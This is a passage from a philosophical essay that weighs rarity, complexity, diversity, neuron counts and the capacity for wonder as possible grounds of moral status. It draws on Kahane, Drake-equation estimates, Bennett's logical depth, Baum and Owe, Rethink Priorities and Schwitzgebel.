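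### If humanity is not alone

Kahane assumes that if other intelligent species exist, there are very many, in which case humanity would lose most of its cosmic significance. In a blog post, *Anybody Out There?*, he argues that if several other Elizabethans had written plays as good as Shakespeare's, the loss of an early copy of *Hamlet* would matter less, although *Hamlet* itself would be just as wonderful. Likewise, if the universe were full of intelligent life, human extinction would be "no more than a sad footnote" on the largest scale.

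On Kahane's view, the deaths would be a smaller part of everything worth caring about in the crowded universe, but they would be just as bad for the people who died, and anyone who killed them would wrong them just as gravely. A person's significance can therefore fall without changing what anyone owes her.

Kahane thinks that no individual has cosmic significance, even if humanity is alone in the universe. Each of us is one of billions of people on Earth, and many more lived in the past or will live in the future. Adapting Jean-Paul Sartre's line "hell is other people", Kahane concludes that "insignificance is other people". If eight billion people shared the value of the universe equally, each would have one eight-billionth of it.

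This is a serious limitation for anyone who uses the emptiness of space to justify protecting each person. The argument supports the survival of the group, which can conflict with the interests of its members. If birth rates fell so low that humanity risked dying out, a government might say that the future of all value in the universe justified forcing women to have children. It would be treating them as a means of saving the species, as a zoo might treat Tukul.

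Humans may have even less cosmic significance if religious believers are right. Kahane points out that if a God of infinite value exists, humans have a negligible share of the total value. But many believers think that every human life is sacred, so they cannot be basing its sacredness on its share of the total value.

### Two critics

The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that the idea of cosmic significance was a confused relic of belief in God. In his view there is no objective value, so human activities can be significant only from a human point of view. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, reports that when people ask whether human life has significance, Simon Blackburn dismisses the question by replying, "To whom?"

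Kahane answers that Williams has confused the source of values with their scope. Even if all value comes from human attitudes, people can still judge that it was bad for a mammal to die in agony millions of years before humans existed. They can also ask how much there is to care about in the universe as a whole. This seems right, so Kahane's question is at least intelligible. Williams could still say that people have no reason to take up such a remote standpoint when they decide how to treat one another.

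Hughes accepts that the question makes sense but thinks Kahane has misunderstood the feeling behind it. When writers such as Pascal and the astronomer Carl Sagan describe human insignificance, they dwell on how small and short-lived people are and never mention that there may be other civilizations. Hughes himself feels at least as unimportant when he imagines an otherwise lifeless universe.

Hughes suggests that people feel insignificant because they have so little power. A mass of warm air can be significant because it turns a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane strikes uninhabited land and does no harm. Human beings are insignificant in this causal sense, because nearly all of space is beyond their influence. He thinks that if they could steer distant stars and galaxies, they would probably feel pleased with themselves. But he sees no reason to despair at their weakness, because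 power is only a means to other things, and most of what people care about is on Earth.

Hughes may well be right about why people feel small, but that doesn't refute Kahane's argument, which is about where value exists. The disagreement does show that such feelings are unreliable evidence, since the same night sky can make one person feel worthless and another feel precious.

### Is there anyone else?

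Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, but according to Freckelton's *The hunt for extraterrestrial life is fundamentally flawed. But there's a fix*, they have no convincing evidence of life on any of them. NASA launched the Roman Space Telescope in August 2026, and its head of science told Central Florida Public Media for *Search and confirm* (2026) that the telescope might find as many as a hundred thousand more planets. Counting planets will not show how often life begins on them, which is the greatest uncertainty.

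The Drake equation is the usual way to estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and by how long a civilization sends out detectable signals. Using a best guess for each term often gives a large number, which raises the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of these civilizations.

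Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the puzzle comes from using single guesses for quantities that nobody knows. In their simple example, the chance of a civilization at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and would almost certainly not be empty. But if each factor is picked at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because the product is tiny when several factors happen to be small. The average number of civilizations is still 100, because a few of the picks give thousands.

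They then did the same with the real equation, using wide ranges for the uncertain quantities. The period for which a civilization is detectable, for example, ran from a hundred years to ten billion, and the rate at which life begins on suitable planets was uncertain by dozens of powers of ten. They found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us. When they accounted for the lack of any sign of aliens, the figures rose to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. These numbers reflect ignorance about the origin of life more than evidence that life is rare, so a single discovery in chemistry could change them a great deal.

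Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, think that this calculation left out an important piece of evidence, the existence of human beings. Many scientists follow the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued that our existence is no evidence of how common life is, because anyone who asks the question must already live on a planet with life. Baak and Snoek reply that one should judge evidence as if one did not yet have it. If a coin has landed heads ten times in a row, it would be a mistake to ignore the result because it has already happened.

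Suppose a theory predicts an average of n civilizations in the observable universe. The chance that there is at least one is then

1 − e^(−n)

which is less than 5% if n is below about 0.051. Baak and Snoek reject theories that make human existence so unlikely. In their own version of the 2018 calculation, this reduces the probability that n is less than 1 from 26% to 2.4%. For the galaxy the corresponding figure falls from 48% to 32%. But an average above 1 does not guarantee that humanity has company. If n is exactly 1, the chance that there is at least one other civilization, given that there is one already, is only 42%. Baak and Snoek also leave out the evidence from the lack of signals.

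In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (October 2026), Brewer, Lewis and Goodman reached a much weaker conclusion from essentially the same formula. They count the places where life could arise in the whole universe, not only in the part we can observe. If there are N such places, human existence suggests only that the chance of observers arising at each one is not much less than 1/N.

The difference matters because the edge of the observable universe is only the limit of how far light has travelled, and there may be far more beyond it. If the whole universe has a million times as many suitable places as the observable part, Baak and Snoek's lower limit for the observable part falls from 0.051 to about 0.00000005, and humanity could easily be alone in the observable part.

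The silence is also less informative than it may seem, because people could hear nothing for a long time even in a universe with many civilizations. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes a simulation of how often a planet like Earth would have received a signal by now. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median probability of having received one was below 42% even when habitable planets were common. It was below 6% if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach the space age, as it did on Earth.

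In *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2024), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues reported that 86.6% of the astrobiologists who responded thought it likely that at least basic life exists elsewhere in the universe. In a separate survey, 58.2% thought it likely that life at least as intelligent as humans does. The researchers warn that agreement based on thin evidence should not produce great confidence.

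Astrobiologists are much more cautious about particular discoveries. In 2025 Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, asked them about two widely reported announcements. Only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on the distant planet K2-18b, and 15.1% agreed that they had probably found traces of ancient life in a rock on Mars.

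### Should anyone's status depend on the answer?

Suppose a radio telescope picks up an unmistakable message from another galaxy while Grace, a hospital patient, is asleep. If her moral status depended on humanity being alone in the universe, it was always lower than people believed, and her doctors have less reason than they thought not to use her in a dangerous experiment. The beings who sent the message would have lower status too, because humans exist. This would all be true even if the senders had died out long ago, since Kahane's standpoint includes all of time.

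A defender of cosmic rarity could reply that the message would change only the importance of humanity's survival. Kahane uses the idea this way. If nobody else is out there, a nuclear war that ended life on Earth might also end all value in the universe, so people have a further reason to prevent one. This argument is plausible and doesn't make Grace's rights depend on astronomy.

People might never know whether they have this further reason. One reader of Kahane's post objected that nobody could prove humanity is alone without examining the entire universe. Lo Sapio (2024), in *The Ethics of Astrobiology and the Cosmic Bet Argument*, answers this kind of doubt with a bet. He argues that people should try to survive whether or not humanity has immense cosmic significance. If it does, its extinction would be a disaster for the universe, and if it doesn't, its extinction would still be bad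 for human beings.

The bet assumes that humanity's survival would be good. Kahane points out that if human beings are alone and create hell on Earth, they make the universe itself bad. Significance makes both good and bad futures matter more, so it is a reason to make the future good, not merely long. The bet also gives no guidance on how to treat any particular person, unless her life or death would affect the species' survival.

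### What infinity does to rarity

The observable universe has about 2 × 10²² stars. Suppose the chance of intelligent life arising at any one star is 10⁻³⁰. The expected number of civilizations in the observable universe is then 0.00000002, so humanity is almost certainly alone there. But if the whole universe has 10³² stars, it should contain about 100 civilizations, and if it is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many. As Kahane mentions, people might even have numerous exact doubles. In such a universe, nothing with any real chance of arising at each star would be rare in number.

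Someone who thinks life is extremely rare has a particular reason to take this possibility seriously. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) considers how often life would begin in a single history of the universe. Suppose the expected number of separate origins is 0.01. If life begins at all, there is about a 99.5% chance that it begins only once, which fits what people observe. But the chance of it beginning at all was only about 1%, so it is surprising that anyone is here.

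A much larger universe would remove the surprise by providing more places for life to begin, but it would probably also contain other life. It is therefore hard to believe both that life is extraordinarily improbable and that it exists only on Earth without accepting that human existence was an enormous stroke of luck.

Kahane's comparison of value does not work in an infinite universe. Eight billion people are 0% of an infinite population, and so are the inhabitants of a trillion planets. If everyone on Earth died, there would still be infinitely many people, but hardly anyone would conclude that the deaths made no difference. This suggests that the badness of a death does not depend on how large a share of the total it removes.

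Lightman's figure would still hold in an infinite universe, because living matter could be a billionth of a billionth of all matter in every region. A defender of rarity could therefore count life per star or per tonne of matter rather than in total. But this again makes the value of living things depend on how much lifeless matter surrounds them, and marmalade would still be more special than people because there is less of it per tonne of matter.

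Another option is to count only the life that humans could ever encounter. A reader of Kahane's post observed that, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, nothing that leaves Earth now, not even light, can ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light years away. The reader doubted that beings who can never affect us could change how important we are. If they can't change it, humanity may be alone in the relevant sense even if the universe is infinite.

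Whether anyone else is within reach matters in practice, because beings who are too far away could never repair what humans ruin. But it would be strange if humans became more valuable in themselves when others moved out of reach. Galaxies move out of reach all the time. If one of them held the only other civilization we could have reached, then on this view everyone on Earth would become more valuable the moment it crossed the limit, although nobody on either planet would notice any change.

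## Complexity and variety

Unlike rarity, complexity does not depend on what else exists, so it could give a thing intrinsic value. But people measure complexity in several ways, and one of the best-known measures gives its highest scores to things that nobody values.

### Noise, pi and a genome

Imagine four computer files, each a million bits long. One contains only zeros, another the results of a million coin tosses, another the binary digits of pi, and another a genome of half a million letters. (DNA has four letters, so a computer can store each letter in two bits.)

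The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes it as the smallest number of bits from which a computer can reconstruct the file, so it is the limit on how far the file can be compressed. A one-line program can print a million zeros, and a slightly longer one can calculate pi. A file of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern, so its program has to contain every toss and is about a million bits long. The genome has some repetition, but its program is still far longer than the one for pi.

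On this measure the coin tosses are the most complex of the four. If Kolmogorov complexity made things valuable, replacing every letter of *Middlemarch* with a random one would improve the novel. The physicist Charles Bennett argues that the quantity really measures randomness. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he points out that much of the information in a genome records "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different.

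Bennett prefers a measure he calls logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program takes to run. The program for the coin tosses is long but finishes quickly, because it only has to print a list it already contains. The program for the zeros is short and quick. A genome is deeper, because any concise explanation of its sequence would have to retrace a great deal of evolution.

| A million bits of | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
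|---|---|---|
| zeros | very low | low |
| coin tosses | highest possible | low |
| pi | very low | possibly high, but unproved |
| a genome | high | high, if no shortcut exists |

Pi is an uncertain case because nobody has proved that no short program prints its digits much faster. The exact definition also covers cases where the shortest program is slow but a slightly longer one is fast. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be. Those extra bits are like coincidences we would have to assume to believe that the object had a quick origin. If s is 20, believing this is like expecting a fair coin to land tails twenty times in a row, a chance of about one in a million.

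Depth is different from age. A rock that is billions of years old is still shallow if a computer could quickly simulate everything that happened to it. Depth also differs from Dworkin's creative investment, because it depends on a thing's present structure, while creative investment depends on its actual past.

### Does being hard to make give a thing value?

In *Universal Ethics*, Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye base an ethical system on logical depth. They argue that agents should preserve organized complexity, increase it, and support whatever preserves and increases it. They intend these rules for any intelligent being, including robots and extraterrestrials. Under these rules, it is wrong to kill people, wipe out species, burn libraries or suppress scientific theories, in each case because the thing destroyed took a great deal of computation to produce and would be hard to rebuild.

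The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already pointed out a problem with this in *Measuring Complexity* (1994). He accepts that deep things are often useful, but says that depth measures how much work it takes to produce something. He thinks that inferring a thing's value from that work is a mistake like Marx's labour theory of value. If a computer ran for a thousand years to work out a string of digits that nobody wants, the string could be very deep but still worthless.

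Vidal and Delahaye admire Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of transactions, because its great logical depth makes it almost impossible to forge. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that mining bitcoins adds to the world's logical depth while wasting electricity for no evident benefit. He also notes that no general procedure can calculate depth, so the theory gives little practical guidance. Vidal and Delahaye reply that approximations may be good enough. They may be, but even a good approximation would not show why anyone should want more depth.

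In *Computation and Civilization*, a talk to supercomputer users, Bennett (2013) raises a similar difficulty himself. He proposes that a good deed builds something hard to replace, then admits that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answers that we should consider its consequences. The bombing of Hiroshima destroyed a great deal of complexity in a few seconds, including private thoughts and social relationships that nobody could recover from the rubble. This answer correctly implies that the bombing was wrong, but it leaves out the pain of the people who burned. Using a weapon that caused agony without destroying any memories or relationships would hardly be wrong by this standard.

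### The death of a duplicate

Suppose that Lena and Mira are exact duplicates who live on opposite sides of the world. Let x be a complete description of Lena, and K(x) its Kolmogorov complexity. To describe both women, a program only needs to produce x and print it twice, so

K(x, x) ≤ K(x) + c

where c is the length of the extra instruction. If K(x) is a trillion bits and c is a hundred, the two women together have a complexity of at most 1,000,000,000,100 bits. When Mira drowns, the total falls by no more than a hundred bits, or about one ten-billionth.

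Logical depth gives almost the same result, because copying a finished description takes little further work. Vidal and Delahaye say that two identical books have about the same depth as one. In Bennett's example, adding a single bacterium to a bottle of sterile broth makes its contents much more complex, but the billions of descendants that soon fill the bottle add very little.

This is a sensible way to value books, since losing one of a million copies of a dictionary matters little. But it would give a lifeguard who knew about Lena almost no reason to rescue Mira. On this view, if both women later drowned, nearly all the loss would come with the second death, even though each woman would have lost as much as the other.

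Bennett wants to avoid the conclusion that the happiness of many people is like many copies of a good book. He says people would like to believe the two are different, and argues that people's experiences vary so much that they scarcely overlap. He quotes the Talmud, which compares destroying one life to destroying a whole world. An audience member asked whether each tree is also unique, which would mean that beavers do a great deal of evil by felling them. Bennett guessed that individuality fades somewhere between humans and bacteria.

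He is probably right that no two people have had the same life, but this cannot be what makes each death terrible. If it were, killing would become less serious as people became more alike. Ten thousand hens in identical cages may have very similar lives, and on this view their suffering would hardly matter more than one hen's. Yet each hen feels only its own pain, and relieving one hen's pain does nothing for the others.

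Vidal and Delahaye also mention measuring the depth of each component separately and adding up the results, rather than measuring everything together, so that Lena and Mira count twice. One could also try to improve the least complex component, improve the most complex one, or maximize the product of all the scores. They do not choose between these goals.

Adding separate scores solves the problem of the duplicate women, but it also gives full value to the second copy of a dictionary. A defender could say that people count separately and books do not, because each person has a life that can go well or badly for her. This is a good reason, but it has nothing to do with complexity. Vidal and Delahaye have a similar problem. They admit that their measure, strictly applied, would value a genius above an average person, but they recommend equal rights because this seems most compatible with democracy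 and social efficiency.

### Unity and information

The American philosopher Robert Nozick had a different idea of valuable complexity. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he suggested that intrinsic value is mainly a matter of organic unity, which a thing has when diverse parts form a unified whole. Increasing either the diversity of the parts or their unity makes the whole more valuable, if the other stays the same.

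Organic unity gives better results than Kolmogorov complexity for most of the usual examples. A million coin tosses and a million zeros both score low, because the tosses have no unity and the zeros have no diversity. A good painting scores high because it brings many colours and shapes into one composition, as does a scientific theory that explains many different facts with a few laws. Living things also score high, especially those with minds, since a mind combines sights, memories and plans into the life of a single individual.

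Organic unity also avoids the problem of duplicates, as long as one values each whole separately. Mira's organs and thoughts form a unified whole whether or not Lena exists. But organic unity is an odd measure of how much a person matters. A woman who cannot decide between two careers may become more unified when she chooses one, but nobody would think that her life had become more worth saving. An efficient secret police force may also have organic unity, because it combines many skills and departments in pursuit of one aim. Someone could reply that its victims lose far more organic unity than it has, but this again makes their suffering matter only indirectly.

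Nozick traced people's moral claims to their being selves who seek value, not to organic unity alone. One can therefore accept his account of value without having to give higher moral status to whatever is most unified.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes much further and credits everything with at least a little moral worth because it exists, although other considerations can override that worth. His information ethics treats a person, a dog, a river and a computer file all as informational objects. Zenil lists Floridi's four principles: people should not cause entropy in the "infosphere" (the whole world of information), should prevent it, should remove it, and should help informational objects and the infosphere to flourish.

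Zenil thinks this relies on a confused use of entropy, which in information theory measures unpredictability. A thing's entropy depends on which features one looks at. Books sorted by colour, for example, may be completely disordered by author. Low entropy also need not mean valuable structure, since a library of blank pages would be perfectly predictable.

Floridi has a partial answer, because by entropy he means the destruction or impoverishment of informational objects, not what physicists or engineers mean by it. Blanking a library would certainly count. But he needs a way to tell which changes impoverish things. A sculptor destroys a block of marble to make a statue, and a doctor destroys a tapeworm to help a patient. Most people can tell these changes are improvements because they already know statues and patients matter more than marble and tapeworms. And if even a pebble has some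 worth as an informational object, being an informational object cannot explain why people deserve special protection.

### Is variety good in itself?

Nozick's account makes diversity one ingredient of value, but some people think that diversity is good even without unity. Thomas Aquinas ranked angels above stones, but denied that this makes two angels better than an angel and a stone. Hurka quotes this in the paper that introduced his theory of declining value.

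Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, distinguishes three ways a group can be diverse, which he calls variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of kinds in the group, so a pond with frogs, newts and fish has more variety than a pond with only frogs and newts. Balance is how evenly the members are divided among the kinds, so fifty frogs and fifty newts are more balanced than ninety-eight frogs and two newts. Disparity is how different the kinds are, so there is more disparity between a rodent and a frog than between a rodent and a kangaroo, which are both mammals.

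Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, use three thought experiments to test whether diversity is good in itself. In the first, a space capsule will survive the destruction of everything else in the universe, and humanity can fill it with either three cups or a cup, a ball and a shoe. Baum and Owe prefer the mixed set, even though nobody will ever see it. The second experiment replaces these objects with three unknown kinds, called blarghs, criftulas and dombits, to check that they are not simply valuing the objects as relics of humanity. They would again send one of each. In the third, a random process chooses the contents, and they would still hope for one of each.

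Baum and Owe conclude with confidence that diversity sometimes has intrinsic value. The value is intrinsic to the group, since it depends on how the members differ. But their preference may have another explanation. Someone who knows nothing about three kinds of object may want one of each in case two are worthless. People spread their savings across several investments for the same reason, and it would apply even if diversity had no value of its own. The cup, the ball and the shoe are a better test because everyone knows what they are, but many people will feel no preference between the options once they are sure nobody will ever open the capsule.

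If the capsule must instead contain three people in excruciating pain, Baum and Owe tentatively think it would be better for all three to have the same kind of pain than for each to have a different kind. They find the question hard, because the intensity of the pain seems to matter so much more than its variety that it is difficult to care about the difference.

The philosopher Katie McShane imagined a world with so many different kinds of things that it has hardly any unity or cohesion, and thought it would have too much biodiversity. Baum and Owe suspect that people dislike this world because its ecosystems would not work, so their next thought experiment uses a box that makes whatever is inside it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. If all of humanity went in, for example, everyone might come out speaking one shared language and another that nobody else knew.

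Baum and Owe are somewhat drawn to a moderate level of diversity, but on balance they think more is better. They suspect that very diverse systems seem unappealing mainly because human minds cannot comprehend them. Nozick could explain McShane's world more simply by saying that it has plenty of diversity but very little unity. Baum and Owe come close to this view when they say that overall patterns also matter. Given a hundred objects, they would choose eighty to ninety kinds instead of a hundred, so that some kinds had more members than others.

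In the last thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange the whole universe in the best possible way. If well-being is good, the genie might fill space with endless copies of whatever arrangement of atoms produces the most of it. One of the two researchers would accept this extreme repetition and use diversity only to break ties. The other would give up a little well-being for more diversity. They agree that diversity is a weak value compared with others.

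This weakens the case for Musk's hope that a superintelligent AI would keep humanity because people make the universe more interesting. Two philosophers who believe diversity has value would give up little or no well-being for it, and an AI that shared their view might give up just as little of whatever it valued most.

The philosopher Elliott Sober raised a related objection. If diversity were all that mattered, losing one species out of millions would be a very small loss, but some environmentalists care deeply about every extinction. Baum and Owe answer that this shows only that such environmentalists value something else as well, perhaps the species themselves. Neil Levy applied Sober's argument to cultures. He imagined a machine that painlessly turns willing members of a minority culture into members of the majority. Many people would regret the culture's disappearance even if everyone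 who used the machine was better off. Levy thinks the loss of diversity in a world with many cultures is too small to explain their regret.

Even if diversity were very valuable, it would be a poor reason to protect individuals. No single frog is diverse, except in things like its gut microbes, and how much it adds to a pond's diversity depends on what else lives there. Mathieu Bouville points out that most prisoners are men, so locking up more women would make prisons more diverse. Baum and Owe accept that other considerations can sometimes outweigh diversity. Bouville also observes that if nearly everyone in a population is healthy, having more sick people would increase its diversity. Baum and Owe reply that this example is about amounts of health, whereas people who value diversity usually mean different kinds of things. Uneven amounts also reduce diversity by Stirling's definition. But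 valuing a group's diversity could still mean favouring a person because she differs from her neighbours, even if her needs were no greater than theirs.

In *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity* (2023), the philosopher Katie Morrow makes the more modest claim that biodiversity has intrinsic value only in the weak sense that it is valuable apart from its usefulness. She includes complexity among the features that suggest this, along with beauty, uniqueness and irreplaceability. This kind of value can give people a reason to preserve biodiversity, but Morrow denies that it gives biodiversity moral standing or creates duties owed to it.

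### Counting neurons

Some people compare the interests of different animals by counting their neurons (nerve cells), a simple measure of the brain's complexity. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested this as a very rough rule. People eat about 69 billion chickens a year, but according to Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals*, MacAskill's calculation gives the interests of humans thirty times the weight of those of all farmed animals combined.

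The research organisation Rethink Priorities examined the idea in 2022 as part of a project on moral weight, meaning how much a being's welfare should count when people add up benefits and harms. The full report, Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, gives an average of 86 billion neurons for a human and 220 million for a chicken. A human therefore has about 390 times as many. Suppose that a charity can raise the welfare of either ten people or 5,000 chickens by two points each. Weighted by neurons, the benefits are:

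people: 10 × 2 = 20

chickens: 5,000 × 2 ÷ 390 ≈ 25.6

The charity should help the chickens. (Shriver gives the chickens only 12.82, which is half the correct figure, and so recommends helping the people.)

This calculation assumes that an animal with twice as many neurons has twice the moral weight, but weight might rise more slowly. If it rose with the square root of the number of neurons, a human would count for about 20 chickens instead of 390. If it rose with the logarithm, a human would count for about 1.3 chickens. Counting neurons cannot establish which rule is right, so people have to decide on other grounds how much more a human's welfare should count, even though they were counting neurons to find that out.

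Neuron counts often agree with common opinion about animals' moral weight, since humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, chimpanzees more than dogs, and dogs more than chickens. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Brain size relative to body size also gives strange results, since shrews score higher than humans. Shriver also doubts that agreement with common opinion proves much. Ranking animals by cuteness would put chimpanzees above pigs, pigs above chickens, and chickens above shrimp, but that wouldn't show that cuteness determines moral weight.

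A more basic problem is that extra neurons may do nothing. Shriver imagines a small circuit in which one neuron sends signals directly to another, then replaces that direct connection with a chain of five more neurons, each of which always passes the signal on. The circuit now has 62.5% more neurons but responds to every input exactly as before. It is hard to believe that any pain it helped produce would now matter 62.5% more. Real brains tend to get rid of useless neurons, so extra ones usually contribute something, but the example still suggests that what neurons do is more important than how many there are.

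Studies of pain support this. Shriver describes a 2013 experiment in which a computer program was trained to detect physical pain from brain scans, with more than 90% accuracy. The program used both decreases and increases in activity in different brain areas. Researchers have also often found that regions associated with pain are smaller than usual in people with chronic pain. Neither result would make sense if pain simply increased with the number of neurons involved.

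More neurons may make an animal more intelligent, but intelligence could either worsen or ease suffering. A woman at the dentist knows that the drilling will soon stop and can think about something else, while a dog having a tooth removed can do neither. Other suffering, such as dread of an illness that will begin in ten years, may require a more sophisticated mind. Either way, the same amount of pain is no less important in a less intelligent animal, just as few people would think a child's toothache matters less because the child would do badly in an intelligence test.

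Complex brains may also have richer experiences. Shriver compares two people who enjoy blueberries equally, although one notices many more subtleties of taste and texture. If only pleasure and pain matter, that person's experience is no better than the other's. Someone who also values understanding or perception might think it is better.

A complex brain could also distinguish more degrees of pleasure and pain. The philosopher Henry Shevlin has suggested two ways this could happen. More neurons might let an animal make finer distinctions within the same range of feeling, so that it could distinguish more pains but its worst pain would be no worse. Or they might widen the range, so that its feelings could reach greater extremes. Only a wider range would give the animal more to gain or lose, and Shriver finds no particular reason to assume that more neurons widen it.

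Rethink Priorities concludes that neuron counts should be only one part of an overall score. Using them is better than ignoring animals altogether, as many economic calculations do. But Shriver points out that if certain mental capacities are what matter, researchers can look for them directly. The same project did this in 2023, using many kinds of evidence about behaviour and the brain. The researchers relied on many uncertain assumptions, but their middle estimate was that a chicken's welfare can vary about a third as much as a human's. That is about 130 times the share that neuron counts alone would give the chicken.

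### A hurricane, a rainforest and a creature in pain

Complexity may matter only as a sign of sentience, which would be a problem for these measures. An animal needs some minimum number of neurons to feel anything, so a complex brain is evidence of sentience. One can test whether complexity also matters in itself by looking for complex things that feel nothing and simple things that feel a great deal.

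Hurricanes are complex and have no feelings. *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization*, another of Bennett's papers, mentions thunderstorms, people and umbrellas together as forms that matter takes when energy flows from hot places to cold ones. A hurricane may not be logically deep, because its turbulent air soon destroys most traces of its past, as Bennett thinks the sun's hot gas does. But even if it were very deep, a forecaster who could calm it far out at sea would have no reason to spare it for its own sake, because breaking up isn't bad for a hurricane.

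Suppose a rainforest contains thousands of species of plants, fungi and microbes but no sentient animals, and nobody will ever visit it or need anything from it. Many people would still think it wrong to burn it down for fun. Its complexity and variety may well have final value, as Morrow says of biodiversity. But the fire would not hurt the forest the way it would hurt a mouse, and if only sentient beings have interests, nobody could owe it to the forest to put the fire out.

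Imagine a creature with a very small brain that can feel intense pain and almost nothing else. It is far less complex than the rainforest by any of these measures. If a heat lamp is burning it, someone standing nearby ought to switch off the lamp for the creature's sake, even if there are a million others exactly like it, or a few lines of code could describe its brain. Saving the forest might still be more important than sparing the creature a second of mild discomfort.

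Perhaps the clearest example is Bennett's remark that a dead body is complex. A minute after a woman dies in her sleep, nearly all her neurons and their connections are still in place, so by any measure of structure she is almost as complex as before. If her complexity were what mattered most, doctors could prevent most of the loss by preserving her brain in resin.

A defender of complexity could answer that complex activity matters, and that it has stopped in the dead woman's brain. But a hurricane has complex activity too. To exclude it, the defender has to specify the activity involved in feeling and thinking, which means justifying special moral status mostly by feeling and thinking rather than by complexity.

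Complexity may still make some lives better. Someone who can follow the separate voices in a Bach fugue, or remember forty years of a marriage, enjoys things that a very simple mind could not. Her complexity therefore helps explain how much she would lose by dying. It explains much less about why her pain matters, because being burned can be terrible even for a creature that understands nothing about it.

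## The capacity for wonder

Humans have brains complex enough to let them ask why there is a world at all. Some people think this ability, more than the complexity behind it, makes humans special. The capacity for wonder is the ability to ask open questions about the world and oneself, and to be struck by them, with no practical aim. People can easily confuse it with the power to make others wonder. A birdwatcher who marvels at a heron is exercising the capacity, but the heron may not have it.

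### Creatures people wonder at

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes wonder as a combination of amazement at an animal's way of life and curiosity about why it behaves as it does, as Ozy Brennan explains in *The Virtue of Wonder*. One of her examples is Jean-Pierre, a house finch whose warbling she listens to in an online database of birdsong. Nussbaum told *Chicago* magazine that concern for animals typically starts with wonder. People then look more closely, see that many animals are suffering, and feel compassion. When they learn that human injustice is the cause, as with pigs in crates too small to move in, they feel outrage.

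Nussbaum thinks wonder also reveals something about the animal. People watching it move imagine that its movements are "directed by an inner awareness, by a someone". Clare Coffey quotes this passage in The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* and objects that people also wonder at rivers, and at plant roots that share nutrients through networks of fungi. Nussbaum holds that only sentient animals can suffer injustice, which leaves out plants, sharks and nearly all insects. In *Nussbaum's Book of Wonders*, the political theorist Daniel Engster (2025) replies that spiders and sunflowers strive too, and asks why their striving, and our wonder at it, should not be enough for them to be owed justice.

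In an interview with Boston Review, Nussbaum said that injustice means wrongfully thwarting a being that strives, and that striving requires sentience. She allows that insects and plants may have intrinsic worth and that people may have other duties to them. On this view, wonder helps people notice animals that have claims but does not give animals those claims, so a farmer owes pigs just as much whether he finds them boring or fascinating.

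According to *Martha Nussbaum*, a set of notes on her earlier work, Nussbaum denies that some forms of life are naturally more worthy of wonder than others. She grants that it is better to be a chimpanzee than a worm, but thinks this should not affect basic justice. So anyone who wants wonder to justify a special status for human beings must appeal to the human ability to feel it.

### A planet nobody will ever see

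Eric Schwitzgebel, who imagined the AI couple with backups, makes this appeal in *The penumbral plunge*, a January 2025 essay for the magazine Aeon. He asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that humans will never see or affect, and asks whether they would hope it is a sterile rock or has life. He expects them to hope for life, and then for something richer than microbes, such as an alien equivalent of rainforests and coral reefs. He expects them to hope even more for beings with language, love, art and science, and most of all for beings who ask why the universe exists, even if they cannot find out.

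His argument has roughly these steps:

1. It would be better for the distant planet to have life than to be sterile, better still for it to have complex life, and even better for it to have intelligent life.
2. It would be better again if some of its inhabitants wondered about questions they could not answer.
3. The planet can never be of any use to us, so what makes it better must be something other than its usefulness to us.
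4. Earth has inhabitants who wonder in this way.

Earth is therefore a better planet because it contains them. Schwitzgebel takes the value of life as his starting point rather than arguing for it. He makes the planet distant to stop readers from thinking about what it could do for them. In a 2023 version of the argument, *Optimism, Repetition, and Hopes for the Size of the Cosmos*, he asks what we ought to hope the planet is like "independent of its relationship to us".

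The conclusion has also become stronger. In *Philosophy, Doubt, and Value* (2021), Schwitzgebel wrote that exploring the biggest philosophical questions is among the most intrinsically valuable human activities, and repeated this in *The Weirdness of the World* (2024). In the Aeon essay he writes that nothing is more intrinsically valuable. The thought experiment supports the weaker claim much better, since wonder could improve a planet even if something else would improve it more.

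Schwitzgebel thinks wondering is valuable regardless of its results. He is willing to assume that philosophers will never agree about anything and that studying ethics doesn't make anyone behave better, as his own research on ethicists tends to suggest. He also thinks the questions will never run out, because a toddler can answer any explanation with another "Why?" If scientists discovered what caused the Big Bang, people could ask what caused that. He still considers asking such questions a magnificent achievement, even if people do it only occasionally and in play.

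### Hoping for the right thing

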